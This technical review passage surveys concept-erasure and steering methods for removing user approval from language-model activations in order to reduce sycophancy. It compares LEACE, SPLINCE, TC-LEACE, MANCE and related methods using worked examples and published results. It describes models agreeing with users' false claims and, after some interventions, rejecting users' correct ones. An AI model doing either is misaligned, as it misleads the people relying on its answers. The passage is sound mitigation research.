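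LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. In an experiment that erased information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. If approval has only two values, LEACE removes one dimension.

LEACE requires approval labels only for fitting. An "oracle" version changes activations even less by subtracting from each one the difference between its approval group's average and the overall average. While the model runs, this version requires a label for whether the user approves of each claim, which is practical in an experiment but not in ordinary use.

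### SPLINCE

The smallest overall change is not necessarily the least harmful to truth. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed SPLINCE, which adds the requirement that the covariance between the activations and a chosen label stay the same. With truth as that label, the two conditions are

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, t) = Cov(x, t)

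SPLINCE is the eraser that meets both conditions while changing the activations least. Holstege and colleagues assume that task-relevant information lies in the directions that vary linearly with the task's label. The method works as long as the two covariances are not parallel.

In the worked example, P must send (0.6, 1) to zero and leave (1, 0.6) unchanged. The point (1, 1) is 0.625 times the sum of these two vectors, so SPLINCE moves it to 0.625 × (1, 0.6) = (0.625, 0.375).

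SPLINCE's advantage depends on what processes the edited activations. For a binary attribute, SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same direction, so a new linear classifier trained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either. But the later layers of a language model are not retrained, and they may rely on the truth signal having its original direction and strength. In the example, true claims average 1 on the truth coordinate before editing, 0.47 after mean projection, 0.58 after LEACE and 1 after SPLINCE.

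### Why a better eraser does not fix the wrong target

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all subtract a multiple of δ, so they cannot change a linear score that is zero along δ. In the worked example, t − 0.6a is such a score. Before and after each edit, it equals 0.4 for an approved truth at (1, 1) and 1.6 for a disapproved truth at (1, −1). The edits leave only one dimension, so the later layers receive only this score, multiplied by a constant that depends on the eraser. With all three erasers, a true claim therefore receives less support when the user approves of it.

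SPLINCE preserves the truth signal more carefully, but this cannot resolve the conflict that He and colleagues proved between linear guardedness overall and linear guardedness within each truth value.

The solution is to have the eraser instead remove the direction that separates approved from disapproved claims with the same truth value. Within both the true claims and the false claims, approved and disapproved claims differ only by (0, 2). Projecting out that direction sends both (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 0).

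He and colleagues' task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) applies the same idea to activations whose coordinates are correlated:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Q projects onto the space spanned by Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁, the whitened approval signals among false claims and among true claims, so the eraser removes at most two dimensions. After erasure, every linear score is guaranteed to have the same average for approved and disapproved claims of the same truth value in the data used to fit the eraser. Among all erasers of the form Px + b that do this, TC-LEACE changes the activations least.

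The table compares the erasers in the worked example. It gives the results for noise-free activations at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the average squared change over all claims, including noise.

| Eraser | Approved truth moves to | Disapproved truth moves to | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (0.294, −0.176) | (1.176, −0.706) | 1.78 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.50 |
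| LEACE | (0.363, −0.061) | (1.453, −0.245) | 1.67 |
| SPLINCE | (0.625, 0.375) | (2.5, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Mean projection within truth values | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.25 |
| TC-LEACE | (1, 0.48) | (1, 0.48) | 0.96 |

TC-LEACE sets the approval coordinate to 0.48 times the truth coordinate, which is its best estimate of the approval coordinate without the approval signal. This makes the edit smaller and adds no information about approval. The two edits within truth values change the activations less than LEACE does because LEACE is optimal only among erasers that remove all linear information about approval, including what follows from truth.

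TC-LEACE needs both truth and approval labels for fitting but neither when the model runs, so it can be used on claims whose truth is unknown. However, it can weaken the truth signal if the truth direction overlaps, in whitened coordinates, with the approval signals it removes.

These guarantees apply to the fitting data, and estimation errors can leave some signal in new data. He et al. show that when the approval signal is strong, the squared length of the difference between groups that remains after LEACE grows with d/n in whitened coordinates, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a few hundred prompts would be far too few for a reliable fit. Mean projection on balanced data is a reasonable choice for a first experiment with user opinions. With enough examples, LEACE on balanced data or TC-LEACE on unbalanced data should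 damage other information less.

### What counts as no approval

Erasing approval also means deciding what should replace it. A user who rejects a claim has an opinion just as much as one who accepts it, so replacing approval with disapproval would not remove the user's opinion from the representation.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LIBERTy* when they used LEACE to measure how concepts affect models' predictions. They applied it only to medical texts in which a patient either had a symptom or did not. They excluded concepts such as gender, where a change replaces one definite state with another, because they considered erasure not well defined for such concepts.

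Plain projection sets the position along the approval direction to zero, which may not be neutral. In the two-number example from the first section, favoured claims average (4, 3) and unfavoured claims average (1, −1), which puts them at 4.8 and −0.2 along the approval direction. Projection moves both to zero, close to the unfavoured average, so the later layers might treat every claim as one the user rejects. LEACE instead moves both groups to the overall average, which is 2.3 if users favour half of the claims and 3.8 if they favour 80%. Its neutral position therefore depends on the share of favoured claims in the fitting data.

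Adding the same vector to every activation does not affect linear guardedness, so a researcher can choose any b in r(x) = Px + b. If the model should answer as it would without a stated opinion, the researcher can record activations for prompts without an opinion and choose b so that the erased activations have the same average as these. Matching the averages does not ensure that each erased activation matches the one from the same prompt without the opinion.

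A more thorough approach treats "no opinion" as a third value of approval. Haghighatkhah and colleagues handled gender this way, projecting out the directions from the neutral average to the feminine and masculine averages. For approval, the same method would also remove linear information about whether the user has stated an opinion at all. Multiple-choice questions need more directions. In the helium example, the user can favour any of four answers or none, so an eraser may have to remove up to four.

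*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) defines erasure as statistical independence, meaning that the erased activations must have the same distribution whatever the value of the concept. Saillenfest derives from this that an eraser that meets the condition and preserves all other information pairs each activation with a counterfactual, an activation that has a different value of the concept but is mapped to the same point. This suggests a way to test whether approval has been removed without choosing a neutral value in advance. Two prompts about the same claim, one with an approving user and one with a disapproving user, should produce the same erased activation.

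In the worked example, both edits within truth values pass this test for noise-free activations. LEACE fails because it moves an approved truth to (0.363, −0.061) but the same truth with a disapproving user to (1.453, −0.245).

Saillenfest notes that infinitely many erasers achieve independence while preserving everything else, and that different erasers can pair the activations differently. The method therefore also needs an assumption about which activations are counterfactuals of each other. His implementation assumes that they differ mainly by a shift along the difference between group averages. With unbalanced data, an edit based on that assumption would also change truth. A pure shift from approval to disapproval would move an approved truth from (1, 1) to (−0.2, −1), although its real counterfactual is (1, −1). For a user's opinion, researchers can avoid the assumption by running both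 versions of the prompt and measuring the shift directly.

### Inserting the eraser

The most flexible way to insert an eraser is to replace the activation x at the chosen layer and token with r(x) before the next layer receives it. The model's weights stay the same, and the edit can apply to the last token alone.

Alternatively, a researcher can change the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this method for directions associated with a model's persona. Each layer has two matrices whose outputs enter the residual stream, one in the attention step and one in the MLP. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, the edit to each such matrix M is

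M ← (I − UUᵀ)M

The matrix can then no longer write along those directions, but unedited layers still can. The change also applies to every token of every prompt, including prompts in which the user expresses no opinion.

Erasing approval at one layer may have only a brief effect. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an experiment that used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out a galaxy is. Before erasure, a linear probe on the first layer's output explained about 90% of the variation in this measure, and afterward it explained none. An eraser fitted to randomly shuffled labels made almost no difference, so the loss was specific to the direction LEACE had removed. But after the next attention step, a linear probe could again recover the measure almost as well as without erasure, because the activations still contained enough information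 to rebuild it.

Information about a user's opinion could return more directly after erasure. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention heads in several layers carry this information to the last token, so an eraser at layer 12 cannot remove what a head adds at layer 14.

*LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer:

1. Record the activations that enter the first layer, and fit an eraser to them.
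2. Apply the eraser, and run the first layer on the erased activations.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that enter the second layer, and continue in this way to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes what the later layers compute. If a researcher fitted all the erasers to the original model and then applied them together, most would receive activations unlike those used to fit them, and some of the concept might remain. Fitting the erasers in sequence takes more storage or computing time. Storing the activations between layers required up to 500 gigabytes in the original experiments. Recomputing them instead takes time that grows with the square of the number of layers.

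Scrubbing is impractical with INLP, because removing dozens of dimensions at every layer makes a model's output collapse into gibberish. LEACE removes far fewer, but it caused a different problem in some models. Unlike an orthogonal projection, it can make activations longer, and at certain layers they grew until the computation failed. The remedy was to mix the LEACE matrix P with an orthogonal projection R that removes the same directions:

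P′ = αP + (1 − α)R

The weight α is set so that the total variance of the activations does not increase. Both matrices map the concept's directions to zero, so the mixture does too, and linear guardedness still holds.

The original experiments scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, which made the models substantially worse at predicting text. Every word has a part of speech, but approval concerns a whole claim, so a researcher who scrubs approval must also decide which tokens the label applies to. *LEACE* calls for testing much narrower concepts than parts of speech and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

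Scrubbing approval from every layer may also be unnecessary when a user expresses it as an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first attempt could edit only layers 12 to 16 at the last token. Erasing approval in later layers, where the model retrieves its answer, could weaken its agreement with claims, including true ones.

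## What linear removal leaves behind

Linear guardedness requires only that approved and disapproved claims have the same average activation. A nonlinear probe may still tell them apart easily, because it can also use how the coordinates vary together. Approval information that survives in this form is called nonlinear leakage. It matters for an edited model because the layers that receive the edited activations are also nonlinear.

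### Equal averages, opposite correlations

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y. Approved claims lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), disapproved ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so the activations are already linearly guarded and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But the product xy is 1 for every approved claim and −1 for every disapproved one, so anything that can multiply the coordinates can identify approval perfectly.

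The two groups have the same mean but different covariances. The coordinates rise and fall together among approved claims and move in opposite directions among disapproved ones. A linear probe cannot use this difference to reduce its loss. A threshold on x + y still classifies three of the four points correctly, but linear guardedness concerns a probe's loss, not its accuracy.

Truth and approval produce this pattern if x is 1 when the claim is true and −1 when it is false, and y is 1 when the user is right about the claim and −1 when the user is wrong. Approved truths then lie at (1, 1), approved falsehoods at (−1, −1), disapproved truths at (1, −1) and disapproved falsehoods at (−1, 1).

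This limits what any eraser can achieve, because a model needs to represent whether the user is mistaken in order to correct them. No edit can preserve both that information and truth while hiding approval from every possible reader. Setting y to zero would hide approval and keep truth, but the edited activations would no longer show whether the user was right.

Truth labels make this leak easy to find. Among true claims, approved ones lie at (1, 1) and disapproved ones at (1, −1), so a linear probe trained only on true claims can detect approval, and TC-LEACE would remove y. Truth labels help less if x stands for something the researcher has not thought to label, such as the claim's topic. Linear probes could then fail to detect approval even among claims of the same truth value.

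### How a later layer can recover approval

Many neural networks contain ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four such units are enough to recover approval in the example:

| Claim | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(−x − y) | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
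| Disapproved, (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Disapproved, (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The next linear step can add the first two outputs, subtract the last two and halve the result. This gives 1 for approved claims and −1 for disapproved ones, so a linear probe after this layer can separate the two perfectly. Fel and colleagues prove that the result always has the same sign as xy, even away from these four points. Its absolute value is the smaller of |x| and |y|.

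ReLU layers can also create nonlinear traces of approval in the first place. Suppose a unit receives the sum of approval a and truth t, each 1 or −1. Its output splits into a linear and a nonlinear part:

ReLU(a + t) = ½(a + t) + ½|a + t|

Linear erasure can remove *a* from the first part. The second part is 1 when approval and truth agree and 0 when they differ, so it indicates whether the user is right. Together with any other unit that carries truth, the second part reproduces the pattern in the example.

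Such traces do not depend on training. In a small untrained network, Fel and colleagues erased the direction associated with an unwanted feature. A linear probe then explained none of the feature's variation, while a small neural network explained 94 to 95% of it. They also point out that gated units, which multiply two functions of the activation, are now standard in transformers. A language model's MLPs can therefore compute products more directly than the four ReLU units do.

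### Recovery in a vision model

Fel and colleagues observed both the leakage and the recovery in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. They trained it to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images in which every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They placed LEACE at layer 9 to erase the background and continued training the whole network.

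At layer 9, a probe along the background's original direction had an AUROC of 0.44, and a newly fitted linear probe reached 0.59. Nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the two groups still varied along different directions, as in the example with four points. Even a nonlinear probe given only the two strongest principal components had an AUROC of 0.842. Within two layers, both kinds of linear probe could detect the background again.

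Training probably contributed to this result. The labels rewarded any use of the background, so the layers before the eraser could learn to encode it nonlinearly and the layers after it could learn to decode it. Fel and colleagues studied this process in a small artificial network, refitting a linear eraser at regular intervals during training. When they refitted it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe explained no more than 1.4% of the variation in the erased feature, but the network still classified 80% of examples correctly. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it. The nonlinear code grew from about 8% to 27–29% of the overall size of the activations.

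The network also needed nonlinear layers after the eraser to use the information that remained about the feature. When the researchers replaced these layers with a linear readout, accuracy fell to 50%, even though a nonlinear probe could still explain 93% of the variation in the feature.

Only part of this applies to a language model whose weights are frozen. Linear erasure will leave in place any nonlinear traces of approval that existed before the edit. But a frozen model cannot strengthen these traces in response to the edit, and its later layers cannot learn to decode them. Those layers were trained while approval was linearly readable, so they may not use a weaker nonlinear trace. They might still decode it by accident, since they compute many products for other purposes. The DINOv2 experiment does not show how often that happens.

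In a frozen language model, unlike in the toy network, attention heads after the eraser can also bring approval information back from earlier tokens in a linear form. So if a linear probe detects approval two layers after the edit, nonlinear decoding is only one possible explanation.

### Leakage through the choice of an answer

Erasing approval after the last layer may not keep it out of the answer, even though only the linear conversion to logits remains. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that the answer can still reveal the erased property.

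They study log-linear models, which compute linear scores and turn them into probabilities with the logistic function or softmax. For approval Z and activations X, the information available to such models is

I(X → Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Here H(Z) is the average logarithmic loss of the best constant guess, and H(Z | X) is the average loss of the best log-linear model with access to the activations. The activations are log-linearly guarded if H(Z) − H(Z | X) is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, and linearly guarded if the difference is zero.

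Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier has only two possible answers, its answer cannot reveal more than ε about the erased property. The proof assumes that the activations are also guarded against classifiers that report only two levels of confidence, so in effect no linear threshold does better than guessing. Equal averages do not ensure this. In the earlier worked example, the linear score that remains after LEACE still classifies about 60% of approved claims as true but only 40% of disapproved ones.

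With more than two answers, the guarantee fails altogether. For example, a classifier with four answers, whose weights are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), picks a different answer for each of the four points from the start of this section. The point (1, 1) produces the logits 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier picks the first answer. It picks the first and third answers only for approved claims, and the second and fourth only for disapproved ones. Every logit has the same average for both groups, as linear guardedness requires, but picking the largest logit is nonlinear.

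Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with BERT's representations of short biographies, from which they had linearly erased the person's gender. Classifiers that chose between two professions revealed little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers with more labels to reveal as much about gender as possible, rather than to predict professions. Four to eight labels were enough to recover nearly all the information about gender.

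A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its output step has ample capacity for this kind of leakage. But training fits its output weights to predict text, not to reveal an erased property. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that constructing a classifier that leaks does not show that ordinary classifiers leak. Their result rules out a general guarantee against leakage, but it does not show that an edited model would follow its users.

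### Erasing nonlinear information

The simplest remedy is a second projection that targets the difference in covariance. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, call their version CovMatch and apply it after LEACE. It subtracts one group's covariance matrix from the other's, finds the two directions along which the matrices differ most, and projects them out. In the example with four points, the difference is

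Σ₊ − Σ₋ = [[0, 2], [2, 0]]

and the two directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Removing only the first would leave x − y, which is 0 for approved claims and 2 or −2 for disapproved ones, so a nonlinear probe could still identify approval. Removing both leaves nothing at all. If x represents truth, CovMatch has erased truth along with approval, although setting y to zero would have been enough.

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) can remove more complicated patterns. It trains a nonlinear probe f and moves each activation toward the probe's decision boundary, where f is zero and the probe cannot decide between the two groups. One step of this kind is

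x ← x − f(x)∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

where the gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the probe's output rises fastest. It then trains a new probe on the edited activations and repeats the process. In the example, with the product of the coordinates as the probe, the first step moves (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5). Their products still differ in sign, so another step is necessary, and each one halves both coordinates again. This also erases truth, because the gradient indicates how to confuse the probe and contains no information about what the edit should preserve.

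Obliviator instead computes many nonlinear features from each activation, so that patterns such as a product become approximately linear, and then projects out the feature directions that best predict the concept. It repeats these steps and is designed to preserve information relevant to a chosen task. Its output can have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case, as Avitan and colleagues note, it cannot go straight back into the model. Obliviator is therefore easier to use for publishing or analysing activations than for editing a model while it runs.

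LEOPARD, which Saillenfest developed with Pirmin Lemberger in 2025, is also a linear edit, but it learns an orthogonal projection that gives the two groups nearly the same distribution, not just the same average. In the example, keeping x and discarding y achieves this, because each group is then half 1s and half −1s. Keeping y and discarding x works equally well, so matching the distributions does not by itself favour the solution that preserves truth.

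Avitan and colleagues designed manifold-aware concept erasure (MANCE) to reduce collateral damage. They assume that the activations a model produces for natural text occupy a small, structured part of the space, and that an edit does less harm if it stays within that part. The method works as follows:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current activations.
2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the network's prediction.
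3. Find the nearest unedited activations, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most.
5. Move the activation along the resulting direction by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for 60 rounds and train a new network every eight rounds. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ applies both LEACE and CovMatch first.

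### Leakage at a fixed cost

To compare the erasers, Avitan and colleagues took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each, which gave 39 settings. For each concept, they also chose a control property that the edit should preserve:

- sycophancy, with the preferred answer as the control;
- the gender of the person in a biography, with profession as the control;
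- the safety of a response, with helpfulness as the control.

They measured leakage as the accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, and damage as the loss of accuracy on the control property. The table shows the average leakage in percentage points when damage was limited to 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. It also shows the number of settings in which leakage was within half a point of zero at the 5-point limit.

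| Method | Limit 1 | Limit 3 | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Settings at chance, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 5 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 8 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 16 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 13 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 24 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 29 |
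| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34 |

Each average covers only the settings in which the method stayed within the limit. At a limit of 1 point, that was 33 of the 39 settings for MANCE++ and 38 for MANCE+. The figures for Obliviator are harder to interpret because the paper's tables give conflicting counts for this limit, all 39 settings in one and 13 in another.

Gender was much harder to erase than sycophancy. A nonlinear probe identified gender with 74.3% accuracy on average after LEACE and 68.7% after LEACE and CovMatch, compared with 53.9% for guessing. MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13 models at a limit of 5 points, but in only three at a limit of 1 point. Obliviator did not do so in any model at either limit. Avitan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the strong correlation between gender and profession.

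They also tested AmbCE++, a version of MANCE++ that can move activations in any direction, to find out whether staying close to natural activations made the difference. AmbCE++ left 6 to 10 points of leakage, but it also lacked MANCE++'s limit on how far each activation could move relative to its neighbours, so the comparison does not separate the effect of direction from that of step size.

The researchers selected results in a way that favours the iterative methods. For each limit, they picked the round with the least leakage on the test data and reported leakage on the same data. They could choose from up to 60 rounds for MANCE but had only one result for LEACE. The difference between 18.6 points and nearly zero is too large for this selection to explain, but the selection could explain some of the smaller differences between iterative methods.

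The measured damage also depends strongly on the choice of controls. In a separate experiment on photographs of celebrities, Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 visual attributes, using either the five least correlated or the five most correlated attributes as controls. With a limit of 3 points and the least correlated controls, MANCE++ reduced the leakage for the attribute "male" to zero. With the most correlated controls, which included lipstick and heavy make-up, it left 37.3 points of leakage, the same as LEACE. An edit can therefore look precise when tested on unrelated properties, even if no acceptable edit exists for closely related ones. If users mostly approve of true claims, truth would be a closely related control when erasing approval.

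### What the sycophancy result shows

LEACE alone can leave nonlinear information about sycophancy in a language model's representations. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe still identified sycophancy with 69.3% accuracy on average, compared with 56.0% for guessing. In Mistral-7B, it reached 92.0%, compared with 55.1%. These models were frozen, so the information can survive even when no training has strengthened it. Avitan and colleagues conclude that linear methods already solve the removal of sycophancy and leave nothing for MANCE to add, which is true of some linear methods but not of LEACE alone.

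Adding CovMatch reduced the probe's average accuracy to 56.3% and brought it to chance in 12 of the 13 models. INLP, which removes many directions, left only 0.3 points of leakage in Mistral-7B. Both edits are linear, since they project out fixed directions, but they remove more than the one direction LEACE targets. A researcher who checked LEACE only with a linear probe would have missed nearly all the information remaining in Mistral-7B.

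Even a result at chance does not show that the information is gone. AmbCE++ further changes activations already edited with LEACE and CovMatch, without using the labels of the test examples. In Mistral-7B, the probe for sycophancy was at chance before these changes and about 37 points above chance afterwards. The changes could not have added information about labels they did not use, so the information was probably still there after CovMatch, in a form the probe had failed to learn.

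A similar result for gender supports this explanation. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe was at chance after LEACE but 6.7 points above chance after CovMatch had removed two more directions. Here too, removing more directions cannot create information. The probe had only 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, so it may sometimes have learned only to predict the more common label. The same kind of probe measured the near-zero leakage of MANCE++, so that result should be checked with larger probes and longer training.

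The sycophancy examples also differ from the helium question. Avitan and colleagues took them from a collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which users describe themselves and then ask mainly for opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. Most of these questions have no factual answer, and the control property was the preferred answer, not the truth of a claim. A method could therefore preserve the control perfectly and still destroy the truth signal needed to answer a factual question. Sycophancy may also have been easier to erase than gender because it was less closely tied to its control. If so, approval in ordinary conversations might be harder to erase, like gender, because users are usually right about simple facts, which ties approval to truth.

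Low overall leakage about gender can also hide leakage among people of the same profession. Gender and profession are associated, and MANCE++ reduced overall leakage about gender almost to zero while lowering accuracy on profession by only 1.4 points on average. A proof by He and colleagues shows that activations that still show profession but contain no information about gender overall must reveal gender among people of the same profession. Avitan and colleagues did not measure this conditional leakage.

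Finally, the study edited stored activations and did not return them to the models. It measured what a probe could predict from one layer, so it does not show whether any model would have answered differently. MANCE would also be awkward to use in a running model. For each new activation, every round requires a search for its nearest neighbours among the stored originals, then a principal component analysis. In a test on one model, fitting and applying MANCE took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE and about seven seconds for LEACE followed by CovMatch. Because LEACE followed by CovMatch is fast and still a fixed linear edit, it is a more practical candidate for a first test of an edited model's answers.

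## What the edit does to truthfulness and other abilities

No known study has tested the proposed edit directly. That would require erasing either a user's approval or the valence-assent axis from a running language model, then measuring both the model's factual accuracy and how much its answers still depend on approval. Lu and colleagues steered models along the valence-assent axis, which changed their factual answers and led them to write false reasoning in support of those answers, but they did not remove the axis. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* removed a valence direction from Qwen3-4B's activations but tested only how well a probe could still classify film reviews. Pandey edited a running model but removed the direction that separates users' false claims from their true ones, not approval.

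The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments that erase other properties, and from experiments that steer against sycophancy without erasing anything.

### Erasing gender while keeping the facts

The closest comparisons concern gender. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure the classifier's dependence on gender, the researchers compared how often it correctly identified the women and the men in each profession. The typical gap between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy slightly, to 78.1%, but widened the gap to 0.158, apparently because the refitted classifier used other traces of gender. A frozen language model cannot adapt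 in this way, so the gap of 0.084 is probably the better guide to the effect of editing one.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports a similar test in language models. Some job titles are linked to a gender only by stereotype ("plumber"), while others are factually gendered ("waitress"). The researchers gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and recorded the odds that the next word was "he" rather than "she". They then estimated the factor by which these odds changed when a title's stereotype score or factual score rose by one unit, where a factor of 1 means no dependence. The edit was meant to bring the stereotype factor to 1 and leave the factual factor unchanged, much as an edit for truthfulness should remove the influence of approval and keep the influence of truth.

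| Model | Score | No edit | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

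All three edits removed the models' dependence on stereotypes and slightly reversed it. They differed mainly in how they affected the dependence on factual gender. Orthogonal projection damaged it most, and SPLINCE preserved more of it than LEACE. But in the two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE made the dependence on facts considerably stronger than before, so keeping the covariance between activations and facts constant evidently did not keep the models' behaviour the same.

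The researchers edited only the last layer, after which the model converts the activation to logits. They note that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers. Their success may therefore not carry over to an edit that blocks a user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B, which would have to act in layers 12 to 16.

### Steering against sycophancy

Most published edits to reduce sycophancy use steering. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, computes the difference between the model's mean activations on replies that agree with the user and on replies that disagree, then uses it to steer the model away from agreement. This pushes every claim toward rejection by the same amount, so it can reduce agreement without making the answer depend less on approval.

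Suppose a model endorses a claim when t + 1.5a is positive, where truth t and approval a are each 1 or −1. The table shows this score before any edit, after steering subtracts 1 from it, and after an edit removes the 1.5a term.

| Claim | No edit | Steering | Approval removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved truth | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Approved falsehood | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Disapproved truth | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
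| Disapproved falsehood | −2.5 | −3.5 | −1 |

Steering corrects the model's answers about false claims that the user approves of, which is what most sycophancy tests measure. But the model still rejects true claims that the user doubts, now by a wider margin, and the difference between approved and disapproved claims is still 3.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this kind of side effect with separate prompts in which the user took opposite sides of 25 topics, such as whether the Earth is flat or round. The prompts asked the model to reply as a friend in casual conversation. Without steering, the model usually agreed with both sides of seven topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, at an average rate of 93%. Steering at layer 8 cut this rate by 89%. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round,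 by 14% in the main comparison and by 20% in a breakdown by type of topic.

Six of the seven topics were matters of taste. Before steering, the model agreed with the false side of clear factual questions less than 6% of the time. Steering therefore helped mainly on questions with no right answer, while some of the damage it did was to factual accuracy.

The prompt mattered more than the edit. When Buchan asked neutrally whether the model agreed with each statement, without the role of a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before any steering, and the model endorsed every true statement. Rewording the question had already solved the problem in this case, and steering at half the original strength only did harm, reducing agreement with the true statements to 70%.

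In Llama's activations, sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets of directions. Buchan had built it from all agreeing and disagreeing replies together, so its construction did not favour either kind of agreement. The study covers only one model in detail. In Mistral-7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

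More selective steering can improve accuracy after a challenge without reducing accuracy on first answers. Genadi and colleagues steered only the attention heads that best predicted whether a model would abandon a correct answer when challenged. With steering, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 54.8% on first answers and from 42.6% to 53.6% after the challenge. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy stayed at about 51% on first answers and rose from 37.2% to 49.3% after the challenge.

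Combined with the rates at which the models abandoned correct answers, these figures imply that the share of wrong answers corrected after a challenge rose from about 24% to 39% in Gemma and fell from about 25% to 22% in Llama. Steering these heads evidently did more than make the models keep their first answers. However, a simple instruction to stay truthful raised Llama's accuracy after the challenge nearly as much as steering did, to 48.2%, and also raised its first-answer accuracy to 58.5%. In Gemma, the instruction improved first answers more than steering did, but answers after the challenge less.

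Steering elsewhere could damage the text itself. When Genadi and colleagues steered the MLP output in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, first-answer accuracy stayed at 51.8%. Steering four layers lowered it to 41.5%, and steering several layers often produced repetitive or incoherent text, such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". In Buchan's experiments, at least 88% of replies were still valid at the main setting, but doubling the strength brought this below 68%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ablating a single opinion head lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most about 6 points.

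### Rejecting users who are right

Overcorrection occurs when a model resists users' false claims but also rejects their correct ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests for this directly, although it studies training rather than editing. In the test, the user suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% when prompted to reason step by step, but it also readily accepted false suggestions.

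Inference-time edits face the same difficulty. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments with steering and instructions, the more an intervention reduced a model's adoption of users' claims, the more it tended to reduce adoption of claims from reliable sources (correlations of 0.87 and 0.90). A researcher measuring only sycophancy would have rated the strongest settings best, even though they also made the model least responsive to good information.

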